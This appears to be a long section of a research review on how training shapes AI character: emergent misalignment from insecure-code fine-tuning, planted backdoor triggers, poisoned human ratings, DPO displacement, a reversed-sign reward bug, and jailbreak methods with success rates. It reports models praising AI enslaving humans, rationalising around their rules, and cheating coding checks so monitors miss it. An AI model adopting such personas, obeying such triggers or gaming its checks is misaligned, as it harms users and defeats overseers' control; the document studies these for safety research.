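Researchers can also change a model's character by changing its parameters, sometimes with only narrow training. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (*Nature*, 2026), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models to write insecure computer code, and the models became hostile in conversations unrelated to code. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. Because they used harmful fine-tuning rather than RLHF, their experiment can show how compactly a model stores a bad character, but not whether feedback training stored it there.

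The training data paired 6,000 simple coding requests with code that contained an undisclosed security flaw. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press summary of the paper, the fine-tuned GPT-4o wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original model. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025) reports a rate of 5.9% on a larger set. When asked for philosophical thoughts, the model proposed that AI should enslave humans, and at other times it praised the Nazis.

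Several comparisons help rule out simpler explanations. Evans (2025), one of Betley's co-authors, explained in a talk, *Emergent Misalignment*, that training on secure code produced no hostility. Training on the same kind of insecure code produced essentially none when the user had asked for it and given a reason. The intention behind the code therefore seems to matter, not just the flaws. The fine-tuned model also differed from a jailbroken model, which had been trained to accept harmful requests. The fine-tuned model still refused most of those requests, but it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often.

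In Evans's explanation, training reweights characters much as prompts do in Nardo's account. A malicious assistant is much more likely than a well-meaning one to hide flaws in a beginner's code, so each training step makes the assistant slightly more malicious. A model that was malicious only when writing code would fit the data just as well, but nothing in the data rewards the model for staying kind elsewhere.

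In another version of the experiment, the researchers trained a model to write insecure code only when a request contained a backdoor trigger. The model's hostility also appeared only with the trigger. This shows that a model can have a bad character that ordinary tests don't reveal. Nardo suspected the same of jailbroken chatbots, but here the researchers had planted the trigger on purpose.

A link can also form without a planted phrase. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. But with only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22% when they asked it to answer inside a code template. GPT-4.1 reached 31% under the same conditions. In another experiment, they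 trained models on poisonous fish recipes and harmless recipes without fish, and the models gave harmful answers only when a question involved fish or the sea.

Dubiński and colleagues further trained models that had already been trained on insecure code, using up to 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations. The models then did well on standard questions but could still misbehave when a prompt resembled the coding data. The remedies they tested often reduced misbehaviour on those prompts too, so the results are better evidence that good training leaves some bad behaviour in place than that it makes the behaviour worse.

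One of their results looks more like an opposite character. In some experiments, every harmful training example came with an instruction that made the behaviour seem acceptable, which was meant to stop the model from learning it as a general habit. Afterwards, instructions with a similar form brought out broad misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite. But harmless ones did too, so the model may have been responding to the form of the instruction rather than to a connection between a trait and its reverse.

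### Models without safety training

Emergent misalignment also occurs in base models, which suggests that it doesn't depend on a good character created by RLHF. Evans described experiments in which base models fine-tuned on insecure code were even more misaligned than instruction-tuned models. The researchers asked both kinds of model questions in a format that resembled the coding prompts, because base models otherwise replied with code. Evans raised the Waluigi effect and answered that the base model "seems to have the same propensity".

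OpenAI made a similar comparison in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025). The researchers fine-tuned two versions of GPT-4o on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. One version had gone through safety training, while the other had learned to be helpful but not to refuse harmful requests. Both became broadly misaligned, to a similar degree. In separate experiments, the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward two such versions of the reasoning model o3-mini for bad answers, and the one without safety training became substantially more misaligned.

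This is closer to a test of Nardo's claim than the experiments with prompts, because it compares models with and without training towards the good character. Safety training didn't make the bad character easier to produce in either experiment. However, the version of GPT-4o without safety training wasn't a neutral starting point, because OpenAI had trained it to answer every request and it already gave misaligned answers 7% of the time, mostly in a few narrow areas. The experiments also measured how easily further training produces a bad character, and prompts might work differently.

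A bad character may still be easier to instil than an arbitrary one. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) trained models with equal numbers of examples either to speak as the mathematician Ada Lovelace or to show emergent misalignment. When challenged on their false claims, the Lovelace models defended them 1.7% to 10% of the time, and the misaligned models 33% to 49%. The misaligned models also repeated their false claims more consistently in new settings. But playing a historical figure and giving bad advice are very different tasks, and the comparison doesn't show whether earlier safety training contributed to the gap.

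### A feature for a toxic character

Wang and colleagues also looked for the bad character inside GPT-4o. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Each feature corresponds to a direction in that activity. They trained the autoencoder on text from GPT-4o's pre-training data, then measured 2.1 million features before and after GPT-4o learned to give bad advice.

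The researchers selected the 1,000 features whose activity had risen the most on 44 test questions. They then used a method called steering, adding each feature's direction to the model's activity to see whether the model misbehaved. Ten of these features strongly affected misalignment. The strongest was most active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. It was also active on jailbreaks that ask a model to adopt a character.

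Steering the original GPT-4o towards the feature made it answer like a comically evil character, and steering misaligned models away from it suppressed their misbehaviour. In the models the researchers examined, the change in this one feature separated the misaligned from the aligned without error. The feature became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, before the usual tests detected any misalignment.

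These findings support the idea that a bad character can be stored compactly. One feature, a direction in GPT-4o's internal activity, was enough to produce many kinds of bad behaviour, and even reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each response, could bring out such behaviour. Steering with this feature made the model recommend illegal acts more often but didn't increase its factual errors, so the feature wasn't a complete opposite of ChatGPT. Several of the other nine features represented sarcasm or satire, including one for sarcastic descriptions of the opposite of common sense. Different kinds of bad advice activated different mixtures of features. Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that examples of one kind of harm don't elicit every other kind.

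The feature probably comes largely from text prediction, since it responds so strongly to characters in ordinary writing. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) report related evidence in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, where a pre-trained model's internal activity on the test questions could be used to predict how aligned its answers to them would be after narrow fine-tuning. Neither study measured whether RLHF makes a toxic character easier to activate. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after harmful fine-tuning, and testing the effect of RLHF would require the same measurements before and after RLHF.

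The reasoning of some misaligned o3-mini models included names for the role they were playing, such as "bad boy persona" or "AntiGPT", which is a more literal hint of an opposite character. People had written online about jailbreaks and rebellious chatbots, so a model could learn about an anti-ChatGPT from text alone.

Wang and colleagues found that training on about 120 examples of secure code nearly eliminated the misalignment caused by insecure code, bringing it down to 0.1%. Good health advice worked almost as well. But Dubiński and colleagues later found that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave when a prompt contains a cue from its old training, so a bad character may be harder to remove than Wang's results suggest.

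Harmful fine-tuning may also damage a model's general ability to play characters. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, had models answer a moral questionnaire as 100 different people, on a scale from 0 to 5. GPT-4o chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers before fine-tuning, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after training on insecure code. Across four families of models, answers by the same character also became less consistent. Much of this inconsistency also appeared after harmless fine-tuning, but insecure code made it worse. The models' scores on a general knowledge test didn't clearly fall. Fine-tuning that makes a model hostile may therefore make all its characters cruder, rather than only changing which one it plays.

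### Traits that pass between similar characters

Nardo argues from description length that a character and its opposite are close neighbours, because reversing the traits takes little extra information. *Story Imprinting* (2026) offers a way to see which characters a model treats as neighbours. Researchers fine-tuned models on short stories about people, then checked which of those people's habits appeared in the assistant's ordinary conversations.

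In one experiment, half of 8,000 stories featured helpful characters and the other half dismissive ones. When somebody told them not to do something, the helpful characters started talking about bees and the dismissive ones about crows. The researchers also swapped the two habits, in case one was easier to learn. After training on the stories, Kimi-K2.6, an open model, adopted the helpful characters' habit in about 50% of test conversations and the dismissive characters' in about 10%. The gap was smaller when polite people asking for help replaced the dismissive characters. The model then adopted the helpful characters' habit about 30% of the time and the polite people's about 20%.

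The model had learned both habits. When the researchers told it to be dismissive, the dismissive characters' habit became the more common one. The pattern largely held in a base model too, so it doesn't require RLHF. Characters with similar dispositions seem to share traits, while the opposite character has separate traits that appear when a prompt brings it out. This goes against the idea that the opposite of a good assistant easily picks up whatever the assistant learns, though it doesn't show how much prompting it takes to bring out the opposite character.

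Another experiment gives some support to Nardo's fear of characters who behave well until something provokes them. The researchers trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 stories, including 100 about a helpful person who starts giving subtly harmful advice after being insulted. The trained assistant gave harmful advice in 16% of conversations with users who became rude, and in none with users who stayed polite. Without the 100 stories, the rate with rude users was below 1%.

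An assistant can therefore pick up a hidden bad side from fiction, possibly because it resembles the helpful character in the story. If training makes a model more like the helpful characters it has read about, it could also make the model more like those who later betray someone. This route to a waluigi would differ from the one Nardo proposed, since it depends on similarity instead of opposition. The experiment doesn't show that this happens in real chatbots, which read most of their fiction before they learn to be assistants. The 100 stories also all used the same trigger and response, and ordinary fiction is far more varied.

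### A direct test

Researchers could test Nardo's prediction directly by training many copies of one base model, half towards a trait such as politeness and half towards something neutral, such as answering in lists. Both groups would need the same prompts, number of examples and training method. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes controls of this kind for harmful fine-tuning. All but one of its harmful datasets have a harmless counterpart with the same prompts, subject and format, and training on the counterparts hardly changed the models' behaviour.

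The researchers would then try to bring out rudeness in both groups and in the untouched base model. They would also try to bring out several unrelated characters that are about as common in ordinary writing. They would put equal effort into each, using prompts of equal length, the same number of attempts and, for automated attacks, the same search time. The surrounding text should also match, because in Zhou and colleagues' base models, adding a trait to a long description of a person had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. Some prompts should suggest a rude character without using the word "rude", in case the polite models have merely become better at following instructions about manners.

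Success rates near 0% or 100% leave little room for change, so odds are a better basis for comparison:

excess = (odds of the opposite after trait training ÷ odds of the opposite after neutral training) ÷ (the same ratio for unrelated characters)

Suppose that, after neutral training, every kind of prompt succeeds half the time (odds of 1). After politeness training, prompts for rudeness succeed 80% of the time (odds of 4) and prompts for unrelated characters 67% of the time (odds of 2). The excess is 4 ÷ 2 = 2. Politeness training has made the model better at playing characters in general, and has doubled the odds of rudeness on top of that. An excess of 1 would mean that training changed the odds of rudeness only as much as those of unrelated characters, and an excess below 1 would mean that it protects against rudeness in particular.

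An excess above 1 would support Nardo's rule, but the trained model could still be safer than its base model. If the same prompts made the base model rude 90% of the time, politeness training would have reduced rudeness even under attack. Repeating the experiment with SFT, DPO and RLHF would show whether the training method matters, as it should if raters' scores protect characters who hide.

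## Experiments in which correction taught the unwanted behaviour

Training against a behaviour sometimes produces more of it, even when no prompt asks the model to play a character. The clearest examples come from faults in the corrective signal, including one that affects DPO, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

### A response outside the pair

For one pair, DPO's loss is

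−log σ( λ · [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π(y⁻|x) ) − log( π₀(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

Training can change only the first ratio, the preferred response's probability divided by the rejected one's. The loss therefore falls even if the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the rejected one's probability falls by a larger proportion. Razin, Malladi and colleagues call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024). Probabilities add up to one, so when both responses in the pair lose probability, some other response must gain it.

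Suppose that a model has three possible responses to a harmful request. Raters preferred a polite refusal to a curt one, and the harmful answer wasn't in the pair. With λ at 1, training could end in either of these ways:

| | Before training | Good outcome | Bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite refusal (preferred) | 50% | 86.4% | 20% |
| Curt refusal (rejected) | 45% | 8.6% | 2% |
| Harmful answer | 5% | 5% | 78% |
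| DPO loss | 0.69 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The polite refusal ends up ten times as likely as the curt one in both outcomes, so the loss is the same. In the bad outcome, the model has the same probabilities as an ideal RLHF model whose reward model scored the harmful answer 3.7 points above the polite refusal, even though no rater compared those two answers.

RLHF with a separate reward model has some protection against this. It samples the model's own responses during training, so if a harmful answer became common, the reward model would score it, presumably low. DPO, by contrast, usually trains on a fixed set of response pairs. Reinforcement learning can still have a milder version of the problem. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) examines GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the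 group's average. The probability of correct responses sometimes rose only slightly, or even fell.

### Why the opposite can gain

Razin and colleagues' theory also explains how the probability can go to a response with the opposite meaning. A language model represents the text so far as a list of numbers, called its internal state. It also has a list of numbers for every token. The better a token's list matches the internal state, the more likely the model is to produce that token. DPO shifts the internal state towards the preferred token's list minus the rejected token's list.

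A two-number example shows what can go wrong. Let the first number stand for disagreement and the second for emphasis, with "No" at (1, 0), "Never" at (1.5, 1) and "Yes" at (−1, 0). If training prefers "No" to "Never", it shifts the internal state by (−0.5, −1), which is away from emphasis but also away from disagreement. The score of "Never" falls by 1.75 and that of "No" by 0.5, so the gap between them widens as intended. But the score of "Yes" rises by 0.5. (This leaves out the changes that training makes to the tokens' own lists.)

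Razin and colleagues observed the same thing in real models. In each run, they used DPO to train a model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, and they averaged the results over ten such prompts. When they trained the small model OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as little as 1%, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 98% to 39%, and "No" and "Never" became more likely. Displacement was harmless when the two answers had opposite meanings. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but other spellings of "Yes" took its place.

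This mechanism strengthens the opposite of the answer being trained, and it does not depend on stories or a hidden character. It works because the rejected answer is a stronger version of the preferred one. Unlike a jailbreak, it changes the model's response to the same prompt used in training, so a developer who tested the model on plain requests would see the change.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

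Safety training can easily create pairs of similar responses, because a model that already refuses most harmful requests will often refuse twice. Razin and colleagues had two instruction-tuned models each write two responses to every prompt in a set of unsafe requests, then used DPO to train each model towards the better of its two responses. They always ranked a refusal above a non-refusal and used a separate reward model to break ties. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

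| Model | Refusals before DPO | Refusals after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

These rates are for the training prompts, but refusals fell by similar amounts on prompts the models hadn't seen. The training rewarded only refusing, so the drop isn't a side effect of making the models more helpful. A lower refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean more harmful answers, but the paper includes requests that a model refused twice before training and complied with afterwards.

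Their remedy is to remove pairs that are too similar. They add up the model's internal states over the preferred response to get h⁺, do the same for the rejected response to get h⁻, and calculate a similarity score:

h⁺ · h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²

In tests on general preference data, pairs with higher scores caused larger drops in the preferred response's probability. The number of characters that differed between the two responses did not predict these drops. For the refusal data, the researchers adjusted the score for length and kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, which prevented the drop and raised refusal rates. Adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly rewards the preferred response, also prevented the drop but raised refusal rates less.

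The filter works but discards most of the data. Keeping up to 15% of the pairs gave similar results, and keeping more made refusal rates fall again. Training on human-labelled responses from a variety of models caused no displacement, so the problem depends on how developers build their pairs.

DPO doesn't usually make models less safe. It lowered the average attack success rate in Su and colleagues' experiments. *Suan* (2026) reports that preference training made models markedly more resistant to attack, even though DPO sharply lowered the probability of the preferred responses in the paper's tests on Gemma-2. The effect on safety depends on where the lost probability goes. Displacement can explain why a particular round of safety training backfires, but it gives no reason to expect every round to backfire.

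### Penalised text and written warnings

A model might also learn unwanted text from the examples meant to prevent it. For instance, if a model leaks a password, a developer might penalise it for producing that password, but the model would need to remember the password to avoid it. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, tested whether a model could reveal such knowledge in a different context.

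Roger trained Pythia-160M, a very small open model, on invented passwords, each made of 16 tokens from a set of 26. Roger used DPO to penalise the model for producing any of 2,560 passwords after a certain label, then trained it to produce 95% of those passwords after a different label. The remaining 5% appeared in training only as text to avoid.

At the point in training where the effect was largest, the model nevertheless gave the tokens of these held-out passwords a probability 13% above chance after the new label, or about 4.3% per token instead of 3.8% (1 in 26). Over 16 tokens, this makes a typical password about seven times as likely as under random guessing, though its probability is still only about one in six billion trillion.

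The effect was consistent across eight runs, but it required an artificial set-up. It disappeared when Roger left out the labels or didn't freeze half of the network while penalising the passwords. It appeared only in some of the Pythia models, and only when fewer than 25% of the passwords were held out. The training also directly rewarded the model for reusing most of the penalised passwords, which normal safety training would not do.

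Roger doubts that this effect explains jailbreaks of ChatGPT, because those jailbreaks mostly bring out text the model could already produce before safety training. Base models are trained on plenty of hate speech, so they can produce it without learning it from penalties. The risk is greater for rare information, such as a leaked password or an unpublished security flaw.

Written warnings are a weaker form of correction. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Learning from Negative Examples*, fine-tuned a small Llama model on insecure code labelled with warnings not to use it. The model then wrote insecure code in 76.7% of its outputs, compared with 83.3% after training on the same kind of code without warnings and 16.7% before fine-tuning. It also copied the warnings in every output. Training on prose descriptions of security flaws, without any code, raised the rate of insecure code to 33.3%.

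This resembles Nardo's point that rules tend to appear near violations. In the training data, insecure code always followed the warning, and the model learned that pattern. But SFT trains a model to imitate everything in an example, so nothing in this training penalised the code. The percentages could also have come from as few as 30 outputs per condition, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the warnings. In Anil and colleagues' experiment, a warning placed in the prompt rather than the training data greatly reduced harmful answers.

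### A reward with the wrong sign

*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) describes a programming bug at OpenAI that year that reversed the effect of human feedback. Researchers were training GPT-2 to continue passages from books in a positive and happy way, and had told raters to treat sexually explicit or otherwise offensive continuations as strongly negative. The bug flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text, even when the opening was innocent.

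Flipping the reward would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty. The net effect was that training still kept the model close to natural language while it favoured the lowest-scoring text. In the notation used for the ideal RLHF model, the target became

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) · exp( −r(x, y) / λ ) / Z(x)

Suppose offensive continuations have 0.1% of the starting probability and score 10 points below all others, with λ at 1. Normal training would reduce their share to about one in 22 million. With the sign reversed, training would raise it to 96%. According to OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019), the researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished.

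The model wrote what the raters' instructions most strongly discouraged, rather than sad stories, the literal opposite of happy ones. A reward model that can recognise forbidden text will reward that text if its sign is reversed. This is the best practical illustration of Nardo's argument that traits are complex but signs are simple. However, reversing the sign took a change to the training code. A user who can only write prompts has no equivalent way to reverse it, and the accident doesn't show that correctly trained models are easier to reverse with a prompt.

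*Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area was enough to reverse its preferences in seven others. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. Reversing preferences this way also requires access to training.

### Corrupted ratings

Raters have some influence over a model's training, since their choices determine what the reward model learns. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater who tries to plant a backdoor trigger that makes the model give harmful answers. The experiments used Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a public collection of ratings from Anthropic.

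Corrupting 0.5% of the ratings was enough to lower the reward model's accuracy at picking the safer of two responses from about 75% to 44% when the trigger was present. Its accuracy on ordinary prompts did not fall, so a normal test would have missed the problem.

The finished chatbot was much harder to corrupt. The trigger worked reliably only when about 5% of the ratings were corrupted, which Rando and Tramèr think is probably impractical. Corrupting 3% was enough if reinforcement learning ran for twice as long, although the trigger was then less effective. It was also enough if the corrupted ratings all concerned one harmful topic, but then the trigger had little effect on other topics. These figures assume that the developer doesn't check the ratings and uses the same prompts for the reward model and for reinforcement learning.

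RLHF was harder to corrupt than SFT, but once corrupted, it spread the unwanted behaviour to more prompts and topics. An earlier attack on SFT, which Rando and Tramèr discuss, needed only about 100 corrupted examples but affected only specific behaviours. When Rando and Tramèr applied SFT alone to their own corrupted data, the trigger didn't carry over to new prompts and topics, even with 10% of the data corrupted. After RLHF it did carry over, just as good behaviour learned through RLHF extends beyond the prompts that raters saw.

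The trigger had no effect on models trained with RLHF on honest ratings, and these models were considerably less harmful than those trained with SFT alone. The experiment is a reason to protect ratings from tampering, but it does not suggest that honest ratings create similar triggers.

### Later training that rewards misbehaviour

Developers often follow safety training with more reinforcement learning, which can reward misbehaviour by accident. If safety training makes misbehaviour easier to reach, a model with that training should learn to misbehave for reward faster than the same model without it.

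Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b to follow a written constitution, which included rules against causing harm and against cheating on tests. They then used reinforcement learning to reward these models and the original for giving harmful answers to requests disguised as maths problems. The models trained on the constitution learned this behaviour more slowly. Halfway through, they gave harmful answers to 60% of new requests of this kind, compared with 82% for the original model, but by the end the rates were about the same.

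The delay may have had little to do with the rule against harm, since a model whose constitution lacked that rule learned about as slowly. Continuing to reward models for following the constitution on some other prompts slowed the change further, but the rate still reached 65%. Reminding the trained models of their constitution didn't restore their refusals.

After training on the constitution, the models also made more excuses for harmful answers, because they now had rules to argue around. Before 92% of these answers, they argued in their reasoning that their rules didn't apply, for example because a weapon was small. The original model did so before 34% of its own. In separate coding experiments, the models with a constitution also learned to cheat, and automatic monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating. Khursheed and colleagues compared these models with one that OpenAI had already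 safety-trained, so the results show the effect of additional training, not of safety training as a whole.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026), in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, came closer to testing safety training as a whole. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, to satisfy simulated users. Half of the users rewarded short-sighted advice or agreement. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated these users than the rest.

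| Setting | Harmful behaviour | Correlation with model size |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | Encouraging harmful habits | −0.84 |
| General advice | Encouraging a first harmful act | +0.81 |
| Political questions | Siding with the user's ideology | +0.72 |

Larger models exploited vulnerable users less when acting as therapists, but more in the other two settings. When the researchers changed the advice setting step by step to resemble the therapy one, the difference largely disappeared. Casting the chatbot as a therapist reduced the difference, but they also had to stop the model from inferring a user's vulnerability from writing style. Larger models seem to be better both at following an explicit cue to be careful and at detecting an unspoken wish for approval. A model's earlier resistance to jailbreaks hardly predicted its behaviour in any of the settings.

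Despite the paper's title, the reversal concerns model size, not safety training. The researchers isolated the effect of safety training only in the therapy setting, where they also trained two seven-billion-parameter base models. Both became about as exploitative as the smallest chat models, while chat models of the same size showed little or no exploitation. Eshuijs and colleagues explain that reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses the model produces, and safety-trained models rarely produce harmful ones. This small but direct comparison of base and chat models favours safety training.

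Penalties can also teach a model to avoid violations when a program can check for them reliably. In *Shortcuts and Boundaries* (2026), a model completed tasks without exceeding its permissions in 72.9% of attempts before training. Training that rewarded only task completion reduced this to 25.0%, whereas training that also penalised violations raised it to 91.7%.

### Suppression that lasts

Suppressed behaviour can return during later training even if nobody rewards it. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) deliberately made gpt-oss-20b misbehave, corrected it in several ways and then trained it further. One version followed planted hints to wrong answers on 70.3% of the relevant test questions. Another, which had learned from insecure code, gave harmful answers to 29.5% of unrelated questions.

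Besides SFT and GRPO, the researchers tested their own method, PEARL, a variant of GRPO. It starts some responses partway through an example of the bad behaviour and rewards the model for recovering. This loosely resembles the remedy in Lee and colleagues' shattering theorem, except that these models already misbehaved, so the researchers didn't have to bring out a bad persona first.

| Misbehaviour | SFT | GRPO | PEARL |
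|---|---|---|---|
| Follows hints: after correction | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| Follows hints: after 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| Follows hints: after 2,000 examples of following hints | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Harmful answers: after correction | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| Harmful answers: after 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

SFT and GRPO at first looked equally effective at reducing hint-following, and both lost some of their effect even when the later training had nothing to do with hints. A low rate of hint-following immediately after correction is therefore a poor guide to how long the correction will last. PEARL's correction lasted longest here, but on the smaller model Qwen3-4B, SFT's was more durable than PEARL's after training on 2,000 examples of following hints.

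Correction with GRPO alone failed on Qwen3-4B. The rate at which the model followed hints rose slightly, from 71.9% to 74.8%, and its accuracy on ordinary questions fell from 46.8% to 25.1%. He and colleagues attribute this to a lack of contrast, because the model gave so few good responses that GRPO had almost nothing to reinforce. A short round of SFT before GRPO reduced hint-following to 1.3%, though accuracy on ordinary questions remained below its earlier level.

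The same experiments roughly test whether correction makes a behaviour easier to relearn. The original gpt-oss-20b followed hints 26.1% of the time, and training on 2,000 examples, most of them with misleading hints, raised this to 70.3%. After correction with SFT, another 2,000 bad examples raised the rate from 5.9% to 35.5%. The odds of following a hint rose about sevenfold the first time and ninefold the second, so the corrected model was at least as sensitive to the bad examples. It still followed hints only half as often after retraining, because it started from a much lower rate.

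## Studies of what safety training changes inside a model

Some of the models that He and colleagues corrected partly returned to their original behaviour after unrelated training, which suggests that correction leaves much of that behaviour in place. Other researchers have studied what safety training does change, first by looking at the kinds of prompt that defeat it, then by examining the models' token probabilities and internal activity.

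### Two causes of jailbreaks

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) traces jailbreaks to two weaknesses in safety training. The first is competing objectives. Developers train the same model to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make these goals conflict, for example by including a harmless-looking instruction that the model would have to ignore in order to refuse. The second is mismatched generalisation. Safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model understands, so the model may be able to read a request in an unusual format without having learned to refuse requests in that format.

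Wei and colleagues tried 28 kinds of attack on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests based on the companies' safety tests. They counted an attack as successful if the model gave a relevant answer, whatever its quality.

| Kind of prompt | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 3% | 0% |
| Rules about wording that leave no room for a standard refusal | 25% | 16% |
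| The same rules, reversed | 0% | 0% |
| Request and answer in a text encoding | 34% | 38% |
| Most effective combination of methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of the 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

As a control, the reversed rules show that the content of the rules mattered and not just the extra text. The encoded requests illustrate mismatched generalisation. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave unclear responses to 91% of them and harmful ones to only 3%, so this weakness came with greater ability. Claude v1.3 resisted every role-play attack, probably because Anthropic had trained it against them, but that training didn't protect it from other methods.

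Training a model on competing objectives can give attackers ways to elicit harmful speech that don't work on a base model. Training it to follow instructions makes it more likely to obey, and an attacker can use this to overcome its training to refuse. However, this vulnerability comes from rewarding helpfulness and may have nothing to do with penalizing harmful answers.

The attack also relies partly on the base model's existing tendency, learned from predicting text, to continue a response that has begun to comply rather than abruptly refuse. Wei and colleagues had no access to the models' parameters or base versions, and they describe their confirmation of both causes as indirect.

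### Refusals a few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, measured where in a response safety training makes a difference. They paired 330 harmful requests with harmful answers from a jailbroken chatbot. At each position k in an answer y, they compared the trained model's probabilities for the next token with the base model's:

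KL( π(·|x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) ‖ π₀(·|x, y₁…yₖ₋₁) )

Here π₀ is the base model, and both models receive the request x and the harmful answer up to that point. For Llama 2 7B and Google's Gemma 7B, the divergence was much larger at the first few tokens than later. Qi and colleagues call this pattern shallow safety alignment. A model that had learned to stop partway through a harmful answer would also differ from its base model at later positions.

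The chat versions of both models began about 96% of their responses to these requests with one or two stock refusal phrases. When the researchers made the base models start their responses with such phrases, Llama 2 7B's rate of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase, and Gemma 7B's fell from 85.4% to between 1.0% and 14.1%. Safety training can therefore achieve most of its effect by changing how a response begins, since ordinary text prediction then tends to continue the refusal.

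A simple calculation shows why this makes a model fragile. Suppose that a base model starts a harmful answer 60% of the time and finishes 90% of the harmful answers it starts. It then gives a full harmful answer 54% of the time. If training cuts the rate of starting to 0.1% but doesn't change the rate of finishing, the model gives a full harmful answer 0.09% of the time. An attacker who can force the harmful opening will get a full harmful answer 90% of the time from either model. The attack raises the trained model's rate far more, but no higher than the base model's.

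Ideal RLHF wouldn't have this problem to the same degree, because its optimal model reweights whole responses, including those that begin badly and then turn into refusals. If the reward model scored such a response 3 points above a fully harmful one, with λ at 1, the chance of finishing the harmful answer would fall from 90% to about 31%. Real RLHF falls short because a model that nearly always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful opening for training to correct. SFT has a similar gap, since people rarely write examples that start to help with a crime and then refuse.

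To address this gap, Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 256 harmful requests paired with refusals. In about half of these examples, the refusal came after up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. The training also included ordinary requests, which helped preserve the model's usefulness.

| Attack | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
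| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Adversarial triggers (two sets of requests) | 36.5%, 65.6% | 18.4%, 19.0% |
| Repeated sampling with altered settings (two sets) | 54.9%, 84.3% | 11.3%, 1.0% |

The improvement against triggers matters most for the claim about prompts, because users of a public chatbot usually can't write the start of its response. Triggers exploit the same weakness indirectly, since an automated search chooses them to make an agreeable opening more likely. They still worked nearly a fifth of the time after the deeper training, so shallowness is only part of the explanation.

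Qi and colleagues also tested the importance of an answer's opening by limiting how much later training could change it. After ordinary fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, Llama-2-7B-Chat gave harmful answers 88.9% of the time. When the researchers strongly restricted changes to the probabilities of an answer's first five tokens, the rate was 4.6%.

### Continuing as the text began

In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (June 2026) derived the shallowness of safety training from autoregressive consistency, a language model's tendency to continue a text as it began. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) pushes up each token's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. Suppose a base model gives the first token of a refusal a probability of 5%, and each later token 99% once the refusal is under way. The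 first token then gets a push of 0.95 and each later one only 0.01, so the model learns almost nothing from the rest of the refusal.

Lyu and colleagues prove that if a base model is nearly certain of every token after some position, SFT and DPO will hardly change its probabilities there. The proof assumes training steps small enough to keep the total change small. Its main condition, near-certainty, holds only loosely in practice. In two Llama base models, the probability of the next token rose sharply after the opening, but Lyu and colleagues count values of around 0.5 as high because ordinary language allows many wordings. At 0.5, training still pushes a token about half as hard as the first token in the example. The theorem explains why training changes early tokens more than later ones, but it doesn't predict how much more.

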